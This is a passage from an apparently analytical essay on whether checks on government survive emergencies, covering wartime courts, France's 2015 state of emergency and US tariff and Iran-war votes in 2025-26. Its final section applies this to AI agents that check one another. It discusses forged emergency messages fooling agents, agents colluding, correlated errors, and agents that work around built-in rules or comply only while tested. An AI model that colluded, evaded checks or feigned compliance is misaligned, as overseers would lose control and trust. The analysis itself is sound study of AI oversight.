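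A terrorist plot or a secret surveillance programme reverses both conditions, because the government holds most of the facts and few voters feel the burden. The survey therefore can't test the deference thesis where its defenders think it is strongest. It does show that an emergency does not explain much by itself, since checks kept operating in many countries facing one.

Even the pandemic had a sudden phase in March 2020, when many governments closed schools and borders within days. Parliaments and courts mostly caught up over the following weeks. Checks may have followed a similar pattern in wartime. Howell and Ahmed found that within 90 to 150 days after a war began, justices were 26 to 34 points more likely to support the government than just before it. These figures cover all government cases, and in those cases they found no overall difference between war and peace. If both results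 are right, most of the jump faded while the fighting continued. But the figures come from the start of only five wars and at most about ninety cases, so chance may explain much of the jump.

### What a ratchet would look like

Whether checks recover is a separate question from whether they weaken. In 1956 Rossiter wrote that great emergencies increase executive power "always at least temporarily, more often than not permanently". The best-known version of this idea is in the economic historian Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government.

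Higgs argued that government expands in a crisis and retrenches afterwards, but not all the way. The ratchet is measured against the size government would have reached without the crisis, because it may have been growing anyway. Suppose a government's power stands at 100 before a war, peaks at 160 and then settles at 125, but would have grown to 110 by the end of the war in peacetime conditions. The ratchet is 15, the difference between 125 and 110. Higgs also thought that each crisis changes what people expect of government, which makes the next expansion easier.

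In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule object that Congress and the courts have often taken power back after wars. They also ask what would prevent legislators and judges who could grant a power from withdrawing it. Finally, they argue that a power that outlasts its crisis may be an improvement if the crisis taught the government something it should have known before.

The second objection has an answer in the United States, where a president can veto the repeal of a power that Congress granted by an ordinary majority. The third is fair as far as it goes, since showing that power ratchets up does not by itself show that the result is bad. The first objection is factual, and the court data support it. Epstein and colleagues found that support for rights claims recovered in peacetime. They found no sign that the effect of war grew with each conflict, as Gross feared, or shrank, as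 some optimists hope. The effect was consistent throughout the Second World War and slight over the nine terms of the Vietnam War.

Howell and Ahmed estimated that, in statutory cases, justices were 14 to 24 percentage points less likely to support the government in the first months of peace than in the last months of war. The three estimates are imprecise, and only one passes even a lenient test of significance. Howell and Ahmed say that they do not rule out a ratchet.

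Checks on American governors recovered more clearly. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) recounts how all fifty governors used sweeping emergency powers against Covid-19, and how many state legislatures then took away powers that governors had built up over generations. Schwab considers this a shortsighted overcorrection that may leave states unable to respond to the next disaster. Some governors now have less power than they had before the crisis, which counts against the ratchet. State legislators could see what governors had done with their powers, and angry constituents wanted them to act.

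### France after November 2015

A national security emergency is a harder test of checks on government. On 13 November 2015, Islamic State gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law that requires parliament's approval for any extension beyond twelve days. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6.

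Under the emergency, the police could search homes without a judge's order, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes or towns. Officials could also ban gatherings and close meeting places. The police made more than 4,000 searches, most of them in the first months. Officials soon used the powers on people with no connection to terrorism. They put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before a United Nations climate conference in Paris, and in December 2015 France's highest administrative court declined to release those who appealed.

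Checks on the French government continued during the emergency. The Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, struck down some of the emergency powers, including one that let the police copy data from computers during searches. Parliament required the government to report on its measures and set an end date for every extension, but it renewed the emergency six times.

On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande announced that the state of emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Hollande reversed his decision within hours, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. Anyone who let it lapse afterwards would have risked being blamed for the next attack, whether or not the emergency powers could have prevented it. That risk is a plausible mechanism of the kind that Posner and Vermeule asked for.

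President Emmanuel Macron let the emergency expire on 1 November 2017, after parliament had passed an ordinary law that kept versions of its main powers. The new versions were narrower:

| Power | Under the emergency | Under the law of October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching homes | Officials could order a search without a judge. | A judge must authorise the search in advance, and only to prevent terrorism. |
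| Confining individuals | The minister could keep a person at home for up to 12 hours a day. | The minister may confine a person to an area no smaller than a municipality, for at most a year in total. |
| Closing places of worship | Officials could close them while the emergency lasted. | Officials may close them for up to six months if preaching or activities there incite terrorism. |

The police carried out fewer than a hundred home searches in the law's first year, compared with several thousand under the emergency. Requiring a judge's approval again seems to have reduced the number, though the most urgent searches had also been done long before.

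Parliament had set these measures to expire at the end of 2020, but it extended them and in July 2021 made them permanent. France gave up much of the power it took in 2015 and kept the rest, as Higgs's theory predicts. It is hard to tell how much of this the emergency caused, because Parliament had already passed tough laws on terrorism in November 2014 and on surveillance in July 2015, before the Paris attacks, and might have adopted some of the 2017 measures anyway. But it would have had a harder time replacing judges with officials in ordinary law if it had not first seen officials do the job.

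### Emergencies and democratic decline

If powers that outlast a crisis weaken a democracy, democracies that declare emergencies should erode more often. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested this in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), using data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative risk, so the absolute increase depends on how common erosion is. For illustration, if four democracies in a hundred would begin to erode in an ordinary year, about seven would do so under an emergency, and most would still not erode.

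The study shows that emergencies and democratic decline go together, but it cannot easily show that one causes the other. An insurgency or an economic collapse can produce both. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts and the press also has a reason to declare an emergency, as Jackson warned. Hungary's democratic decline, for example, began long before its state of danger.

Natural disasters help with this problem because a government cannot choose when an earthquake happens. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, Bjørnskov and Voigt compared disasters of similar severity and found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had expected the opposite. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters to increase their power. Another possibility is that badly governed countries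 tend both to write such constitutions and to handle disasters poorly, so the result is stronger evidence against the claim that strong emergency powers save lives than for any particular theory of abuse.

These data are enough to reject the claims that checks always collapse in an emergency and that governments never give power back. They are much less informative about secret measures, because researchers can count a lawsuit only if someone knows enough to sue, and a vote only if legislators know there is something to vote on. In the autumn of 2003, for example, Bush's surveillance programme was two years old, but a researcher counting American court rulings and votes in Congress would have found no trace of it.

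## Urgency or party loyalty: the United States in 2025 and 2026

The court and cross-country studies mostly compare emergencies with ordinary times and include little about whether the legislators belonged to the president's own party. When Congress gives way in a crisis, its majority may be responding to the danger or backing a president of its own party.

### Parties in place of branches

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties had overtaken Madison's design. They thought a senator's career depends much less on the Senate's standing than on his party's, which rises and falls with its president's. Congress therefore competes with a president when the other party controls at least one chamber, and mostly cooperates with him when his own party controls both. Jackson had already written in *Youngstown*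 that party loyalties extend a president's control into the other branches.

According to NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Levinson and Pildes thought that courts, too, are a meaningful check only under divided government. They proposed giving the minority party powers of its own.

Some well-known history fits their view. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, all of which set Democrats in Congress against a Republican president. The theory may also explain why Bush had to give up more in the autumn of 2001, when Democrats held the Senate, than in 2006, when the danger seemed smaller but Republicans held both chambers. In South Korea, too, an opposition-controlled Assembly ended Yoon's martial law.

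But a Democratic Senate also passed the 2001 force authorization without a vote against it, and a Democratic Congress legalised much of Bush's surveillance in 2008. Parties are also divided internally, and Gregory Elinson's *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* argues that Levinson and Pildes underestimate these conflicts. They matter most when a majority is narrow, because a few dissenters can then decide a vote.

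In a war or after an attack, the president's party has two reasons to support him, urgency and party loyalty, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The United States in 2025 and 2026 offers a better test of the theory that urgency makes legislators stand aside. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and President Trump declared several emergencies over conditions that had existed for years. If the theory is right, Republicans should have been fairly willing to challenge these declarations.

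### How Congress lost its veto

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required presidents to declare an emergency formally, name the statutes they were using and renew the declaration each year. It also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers by simple majority and doesn't go to the president.

Congress could end a national emergency without the president's consent until *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student, had overstayed his visa, and immigration officials let him remain. The House of Representatives reversed their decision under a law that gave either chamber a veto. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. That reasoning also ruled out vetoes by both chambers without the president, so in 1985 Congress amended the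 National Emergencies Act of 1976 to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto, to end an emergency.

Unless the president agrees to end his own emergency, Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to end it, which a senator at a 2024 hearing described as an imbalance of power (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-343*). The president can therefore keep an emergency in force with 34 loyal senators, even if everyone else in Congress wants it to end.

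Congress kept one useful tool. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that resolutions to end an emergency move through both chambers on a fast track, which helps a minority force a vote that the leadership would rather avoid. These votes have rarely changed anything. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO, counts only one emergency that Congress effectively ended, the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, which President Biden had already said he would end. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Twelve Republican senators joined the Democrats on the first vote, but Trump vetoed both resolutions.

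### Emergencies over old problems

Trump declared emergencies about the southern border and energy supplies on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 1 February he declared another over drugs crossing the Canadian border, and ordered tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. On 2 April he declared an emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits and announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent within days.

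Trump based the tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets a president who has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad block or regulate foreign transactions. Presidents had used it mainly for sanctions.

The administration had a serious defence of these declarations. Congress never defined "national emergency" and left the judgment to the president. A long-standing problem can also worsen until it becomes an emergency. In his April order, Trump noted that the annual deficit in goods had grown by more than 40 percent in five years, to $1.2 trillion, and argued that it had hollowed out American manufacturing and left supply chains exposed. Drug overdoses were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Voters had just elected a candidate who promised tariffs. Other presidents had stretched emergency law as well.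 The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a conservative critique, faults Biden for using the Covid emergency to justify forgiving student loans.

This defence works better for some declarations than others. The United States has run a deficit in goods every year since the 1970s, so even if the deficit was a grave problem, it was not unusual, and it did not prevent Congress from debating a tariff. The case for the Canadian emergency was weaker still. American border officials seized about 43 pounds of fentanyl at the northern border in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with about 21,000 pounds at the southern border. The White House answered that even the smaller amount could kill millions of people, which is true but does not explain a tariff on most Canadian goods.

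### The votes on Canada

Senate Democrats used the fast track at once. Their attempt to end the energy emergency failed 47 to 52 in February 2025, with no Republicans in favour. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency concerning Canada, with four Republicans in favour, and it did so again in October, 50 to 46.

House Republican leaders avoided a vote by changing how days were counted. The 1976 act gives a committee fifteen calendar days to report a resolution, so in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward that deadline. The leaders later extended the block to the end of January 2026. On 10 February, three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat another extension.

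The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency. Six Republicans voted in favour, as Desrochers and Hill (2026) reported in Politico, and one Democrat voted against. Speaker Mike Johnson had wanted members to wait for the Supreme Court's ruling on the tariffs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bracher described the same temptation for legislators to let another branch decide, though in his account that branch was the executive rather than a court. Shortly before the vote closed, Trump threatened Republicans who opposed him with consequences at election time. Two of the six Republicans who voted in favour, Don Bacon and Dan Newhouse, had already decided not to run again.

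By then each chamber had voted to end the same emergency, but it remained in force. The Washington Times (2026) noted that the Senate still had to take up the House's version and that Trump was certain to veto it. If everyone who voted on 11 February voted again, overriding a veto in the House would have taken 287 votes, 68 more than the resolution received.

### Learning Resources v. Trump

Two small toy companies, five other small businesses and twelve states had sued over the tariffs. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but let the government keep collecting them while it appealed. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

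Chief Justice Roberts began from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so its whole case rested on two words in IEEPA, which lets him "regulate" foreign "importation". Roberts gave several reasons why these words did not include tariffs:

- IEEPA contains a long list of powers and never mentions tariffs or duties, whereas Congress grants tariff power elsewhere in plain terms and with strict limits.
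- The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.
- The same phrase covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would make part of the law unconstitutional.
- No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century of existence.

Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. They held that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. The three liberal justices, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

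Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under the same words in an older law. Two years after that ruling, Congress copied those words into IEEPA. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a president could block every import from a country but not impose a one-dollar tariff on them. He thought the major questions doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs, and warned that refunding the tariffs would be a mess.

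His argument from history is his strongest, since legislators who reuse a phrase may well accept the courts' reading of it. Roberts answered that one expressly limited opinion from a specialised appeals court could not settle the phrase's meaning for Congress. His argument about blocking imports is weaker, because a ban raises no money, and the framers gave only the legislature the power to raise money.

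The Court did not decide whether either emergency was real. Interpreting the statute required no secret intelligence, so the judges' usual lack of information about security threats hardly mattered. The ruling came about a year after the first tariffs, whereas the justices took 33 months to rule on Guantanamo.

The decision counts against the claim that courts check a president only under divided government. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, and the majority included two justices whom Trump had appointed. Reason's *Gorsuch Blasts Thomas, Alito, and Kavanaugh for Favoring Trump's Illegal Tariffs* (2026) recounts how Gorsuch wrote separately to criticise the dissenters, who had defended the major questions doctrine in earlier cases. One of those cases was *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), which struck down Biden's student loan plan. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett ruled against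 both presidents. The other six justices each sided with the president whose party had appointed them. This does not prove partisanship, because the two statutes differ, but the check depended on those three justices.

Gorsuch also argued that the veto makes it hard for Congress to take back a power it regrets granting. At the oral argument he called this a "one-way ratchet" toward the executive, and in his opinion he gave it as a reason for courts to read broad grants narrowly. The essay *Congress has more power than it thinks* disagrees, pointing out that Congress has other tools against a president who threatens a veto.

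Trump replaced the tariffs the same day. He proclaimed a 10 percent surcharge on most imports under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with balance-of-payments problems. His tariffs on steel, cars and other goods stayed in place because they rested on different laws. Kavanaugh had written that other statutes might leave presidents nearly as free to impose tariffs as before. But section 122 caps the rate, and Trump would need majorities in both chambers of Congress to extend the surcharge past 150 days, whereas under IEEPA he needed only a third of one chamber to keep a tariff going.

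The emergency declarations survived more easily. Trump had also declared an emergency over Cuba and used it to threaten tariffs on countries that supplied the island with oil. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that he dropped those tariffs after the ruling but kept the emergency in place.

The Supreme Court's "emergency docket" has little to do with emergency powers, despite its name. It lets one side ask the justices for a quick, temporary order while a case continues in the lower courts, and they often rule without oral argument or a full explanation. The Trump administration used it heavily in 2025, for example to remove the heads of independent agencies. *Learning Resources* went through full briefing and argument, on a faster schedule than usual.

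### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, eight days after the tariff ruling, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. In this case the urgency was real, at least at first. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised, with a possible 30-day extension.

From the beginning of the war, Democrats forced votes to stop it and lost them. In May, House leaders sent members home early when it became clear that one of these resolutions would pass. The House passed it on 3 June, by 215 to 208, after more than 90 days of war. Brian Fitzpatrick, one of the four Republicans in favour, told reporters that the 60 days were over and "we have to follow the law", according to KIOS's *House passes war powers resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran* (2026). Johnson defended the president, saying he was trying to keep people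 safe from a country that had been hostile for 47 years.

The Senate adopted the House-passed Iran resolution on 23 June, on the tenth vote that Democrats had forced there. Republicans Susan Collins, Bill Cassidy, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul voted for it, and Democrat John Fetterman voted against it (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*). It was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities, according to Zengerle (2026) in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*.

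The resolution was concurrent, a type that *Chadha* had deprived of legal force. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Some Democrats replied that such resolutions still bind a president in matters of war, because the courts have never ruled on that question. A day later the Senate failed to advance a similar measure. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, the House voted against the war again, but a Senate attempt failed by 47 to 49, with Collins the only Republican in favour (Kim, Main and Rimmer, *House rebukes Trump in vote to restrict his Iran war powers*, 2026). The White House again cited the president's constitutional authority to defend the country and his need to act decisively to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

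The table lists these votes alongside those on the declared emergencies. The last column shows two thirds of those voting, the number needed to override a veto.

| Date | Chamber and subject | For limiting the president | Republicans in favour | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Senate, energy | 47 to 52 | 0 | 66 |
| April 2025 | Senate, Canada | 51 to 48 | 4 | 66 |
| April 2025 | Senate, worldwide tariffs | 49 to 49 | 3 | 66 |
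| October 2025 | Senate, Canada | 50 to 46 | 4 | 64 |
| October 2025 | Senate, worldwide tariffs | 51 to 47 | 4 | 66 |
| February 2026 | House, Canada | 219 to 211 | 6 | 287 |
| 3 June 2026 | House, Iran | 215 to 208 | 4 | 282 |
| 23 June 2026 | Senate, Iran | 50 to 48 | 4 | 66 |
| 23 July 2026 | House, Iran | 214 to 208 | 4 | 282 |
| 23 July 2026 | Senate, Iran | 47 to 49 | 1 | 64 |

Similarly small numbers of Republicans broke with Trump over a shooting war and over a trade deficit that had lasted half a century. In the House, Fitzpatrick and Thomas Massie opposed him on both, while the other Republican rebels opposed him on only one. Urgency may have had a small effect, since Republican support for restraining the war came late and fell in the Senate when the fighting resumed. But only 96 senators voted on 23 July, so absences may explain part of that fall.

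### The midterms and the 30-day limit

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gives them at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. The Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* lists high prices, the Iran war and worries about corruption as voters' main complaints. Collins, who had crossed party lines on both the tariffs and the war, lost her seat. Trump vowed to veto Democratic bills.

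Those majorities are large enough to hold hearings and deny funding, but not to end an emergency over a veto. On these figures, an override with everyone voting would take 35 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. In 2025 and 2026, no more than six House Republicans and five Republican senators crossed party lines on any tariff vote.

The best-known reform would require the president to win Congress's approval for an emergency to continue. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would expire after 30 days without that approval. H.R. 3908, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would allow 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House, which could last two months or more because Congress often doesn't sit. Like Ackerman's escalator, both bills would let an emergency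 lapse if legislators did nothing, but they require only a simple majority for approval.

The Senate votes suggest that such a limit would have mattered. A majority opposed the Canadian emergency two months after Trump declared it, so a resolution to approve it would probably have failed. A resolution to approve the worldwide tariffs might also have failed, since two of their opponents missed the tied vote in April 2025. The energy emergency would have remained in force. These votes slightly overstate what the limit would have done, because senators can rebuke a president more freely when they know the vote will have no effect. Some versions of the ARTICLE ONE Act have also exempted emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, to protect sanctions, and such an exemption could have left the tariffs in place.

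Politicians of both parties have supported these reforms, but usually when the other party held the White House. In December 2021 the House passed similar limits in a larger bill, almost entirely with Democratic votes, and the Senate never took it up. A new bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could attach it to a spending or defence bill he wants, but they would have to stay united. According to *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020), a post on the constitutional law blog Balkinization, their disagreements delayed the first impeachment inquiry into Trump by many months.

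### How much each explanation accounts for

Party explains most individual legislators' votes. Republicans stood by Trump on emergencies that left ample time for debate, and Democrats opposed him even in the first weeks of a war. Simple majorities of both chambers voted against the Canadian tariffs and the Iran war, but the law's design kept those votes from ending either. That design also helped some Republicans resist Trump. Fitzpatrick cited a fixed deadline when he voted against his party, and the Court's ruling gave legislators a result they could not have won over a veto.

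Urgency explains the least here, but this record can't show how it would affect an opposition Congress, because Republicans controlled both chambers throughout. The next Congress, which meets in January 2027, could show this in the first month after a sudden attack or disaster, if Trump then claims new powers. If its Democratic majority holds hearings and votes to limit him within weeks, party matters more than urgency. If it lets him act and waits for the danger to pass, as a Democratic Senate largely did in September 2001, Levinson and Pildes have left out something important. If it votes to stop him but a veto keeps the powers in force, they will have survived because of the law, despite the legislators' resistance.

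## Would AI agents that check one another stand down in a crisis or a race?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's databases, with limited human direction. Agents with different owners have begun to deal with one another, and some researchers hope that they could restrain one another much as Madison's branches do. Levinson and Pildes object to Madison that rivals stop checking each other when they belong to the same party. A closely similar objection applies to AI agents, because many run on the same model or work for the same company.

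### Proposals for mutual restraint

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the science fiction writer David Brin argues that only competition in arenas with rules, such as courts, markets and elections, has ever limited powerful people. He expects that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so he wants to "Sic them on each other." They would have to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity tied to specific hardware. People and other AI systems could refuse to deal with any system that had no registered identity. A system that exposed another's misconduct would earn more memory, processing power or physical resources. Brin accepts that cheats can forge identity codes, and he admits, "I don't know that it will work."

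Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that safety requires trustworthy individual systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he suggests dividing large tasks as human organisations do. Some AI systems would propose plans and others would criticise them, people would choose, specialised agents would carry out the steps, and further systems would monitor the work and report to people. This arrangement could fail if the systems colluded. The conditions that make collusion easier include a small number of similar actors, free communication between them, and a scheme that can succeed even if some refuse to join, and designers can arrange the opposite conditions.

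Several papers from 2026 apply the separation of powers to AI agents. In Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026), agents write the rules for their joint work as programs on a public ledger, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge the results. Every agent has a human owner who is responsible for it, and no agent can change the basic rules that people use to evaluate it. A companion proposal, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), compares the arrangement to a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that such rules should be kept outside the agents, because a capable agent under pressure may find ways around rules built into it, or comply only while someone is testing it.

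*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns against assuming that principles from human institutions will work for agents, and proposes testing them by experiment. The failures of human institutions may not carry over to agents either. Legislatures and courts have deferred to the executive because they lacked information or time, feared blame, or were loyal to the executive's party. We can only infer whether each reason applies to agents, so the answers are hypotheses rather than findings.

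### Facts the checker can see for itself

Courts and legislatures often defer because the executive holds the facts. An AI agent checking another could do better because it can read thousands of records in minutes, and many copies can examine different parts of a claim at once.

This helps only if the records come from a source other than the agent being checked. Suppose an agent that runs a power grid asks to override a safety limit because hackers are attacking, and the checking agent finds the attack in a log that the first agent wrote. That log is not independent evidence of an attack. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which separates the agents that propose actions from the component that authorises them, identifies this weakness in its own design. If an agent supplies false facts, the verdict will be wrong however strictly the component applies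 the rules. The remedy is for other components to confirm the decisive facts, or for the authorising component to collect them itself. This is hard to combine with Drexler's advice to limit communication between systems, because a checker with few channels may be unable to investigate an emergency.

Faking an emergency may also be easier with AI agents. According to the appeals court, Yoon used drones to create his emergency, but deceiving an agent might take only a message saying that the system's administrator has declared one. Developers train agents to follow instructions, and a false claim of authority can arrive in the same form as a true one.

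A second agent would help if it were likely to notice what the first one missed. But agents that run on the same or closely related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects a few similar models to power many agents, because only wealthy organisations can afford to build the most advanced models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one deceptive message or unfamiliar situation could mislead all such agents at once, and that their agreement would then look like confirmation.

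Agents that check one another protect against a forged emergency much better when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five agents would wrongly accept a forgery 20 percent of the time, and any one of them can block it. If their mistakes are independent, all five accept the forgery about once in 3,000 attempts. If they always err together, they accept it one time in five, the same as a single checker.

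Real models fall somewhere in between. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome makes almost every forecaster, human or AI, wrong in the same direction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a better measure, testing whether models agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. It found that they do, and more so as they become more capable. Buying agents from different developers therefore provides less independence than it appears to, though neither study tested how models judge claims of emergency.

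### Who is too slow

Posner and Vermeule's argument from speed is weaker against an AI checker that answers in seconds, but it still applies to the people who supervise the agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people struggle to oversee systems that work faster than any human, and that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work if an agent's actions cannot be undone.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI in software security, favours giving agents more freedom when a decision is needed before competent review could be finished and when delay helps an attacker. This resembles Posner's defence of the weeks after September 2001, but the paper's favourable conditions also include that the action can be undone and that there is an independent check whose reliability has been measured. The paper also defends autonomy on the ground that people who must approve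 a great many actions stop examining them properly.

Blockchains give some idea of how much review slows an emergency response. These shared ledgers run financial programs automatically, and many have emergency powers to freeze accounts or pause a program during a theft. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compared 52 interventions with verified timings. Small groups of key holders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes, delegated committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and decisions that required a vote took days to weeks.

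The key holders decided fastest, but their average containment success was 38 percent, compared with 54 percent for the committees. With only nine committee cases, the difference may be chance. Some attacks also finish within a single transaction, before any of these groups could respond.

Agents could follow rules agreed before the crisis, as Holmes recommended after watching the nurses. One example in the AAM/5C model is a policy that forbids changes to a network's routing while new software is being installed. An agent that wants to make such a change has to find another solution, however urgent it considers the problem.

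People can also rehearse agents in a way that no legislature could match. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes that agents analysing satellite images after disasters should earn autonomy in stages. They would first face test questions, some of them unanswerable, and then replay past emergencies so that their results could be compared with what the emergency service delivered at the time. Even then, they could act without approval only on minor tasks such as screening out cloudy images. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) rehearses whole institutions by simulating societies of agents under different electoral systems, charters and rules of debate.

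Rehearsal works best for emergencies that resemble earlier ones. Posner's reply to Holmes, that scripts are of little use in a truly new situation, also applies to agents. If *Institutional AI* is right that capable agents can behave well during tests but not otherwise, a good rehearsal may be weak evidence of how they would act in a real crisis.

### Rewards in place of blame

Training could give an agent a bias like that of the judge who upholds needless measures for fear of blame, even though the agent has no career to protect. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks. When a checker blocks a useful action, the failure is obvious, but approving a needless emergency measure often does no visible damage. If a checker's rewards depend on the failures that people notice, training will push it towards approval.

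The same could happen after training. In Ruan and Zhang's system, agents that perform poorly lose reputation and then lose work. If the people who run such a system count a justified refusal as poor performance, they will gradually replace their strict checkers with lenient ones.

Designers have an advantage over people who write constitutions because they can choose the rewards. A constitution can't make voters blame a judge as much for a needless detention as for a missed attack, but a developer can penalise the two errors equally. Brin's scheme goes further and rewards systems for denouncing one another, which could produce too many objections. If each of the five checkers wrongly blocks 5 percent of genuine emergency measures, their errors are independent, and one objection is enough to block a measure, together they will block about 23 percent. Ackerman's escalator has a similar drawback.

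Rewarding only correct objections would avoid this, but someone would have to establish afterwards whether the emergency was real. That is often hard, because a disaster can fail to occur whether the measure prevented it or was unnecessary.

### Agents on the same side

Agents that run on unrelated models may still serve the same owner. A company eager to release a product might own both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it, and would set the goals of both. The company would be in much the same position as a president whose party controls Congress.

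Even a formal division of duties may not help. According to an analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), dividing duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." Ruan and Zhang's answer is to trace every agent to a human owner and rely on most owners being reasonable. That assumption is probably least safe in a crisis, when the same fear may affect most owners at once.

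Drexler's critics object that if many highly intelligent systems could all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they may find a way to cooperate that their designers did not foresee. Drexler replies that collusion is not inevitable, and that designers can make it very difficult by using many different systems with narrow tasks, conflicting goals and limited contact, since any one of them might expose a plot. The objection applies more strongly to a pair of very capable systems that interact repeatedly than to a large and varied group.

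But checks can fail in an emergency without any collusion, because agents that have all been trained to accept an administrator's word will all accept a forged emergency order. Drexler's precautions against collusion would help only as far as they also make the agents judge evidence differently from one another.

### How a race differs from a crisis

In a crisis, one actor asks the others to stop obstructing it, while in a race, competitors pursue the same prize and each can gain by taking fewer precautions. Rivalry restrains people when each party can block the others, but it encourages recklessness when the only way to respond to a reckless rival is to take more risks.

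Some proposals for international AI policy would give competitors a way to block one another. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* summarises one called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each country's ability to detect and disable rival projects would deter the others from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until the world was ready. Zvi questions whether one of the steps involved, preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres, would do more good than harm.

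*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which no team can block another. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

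Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own:

1. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
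2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it expects to gain ε*se*/μ.
3. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in *n*. It therefore expects to lose ε/*n*.
4. Gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

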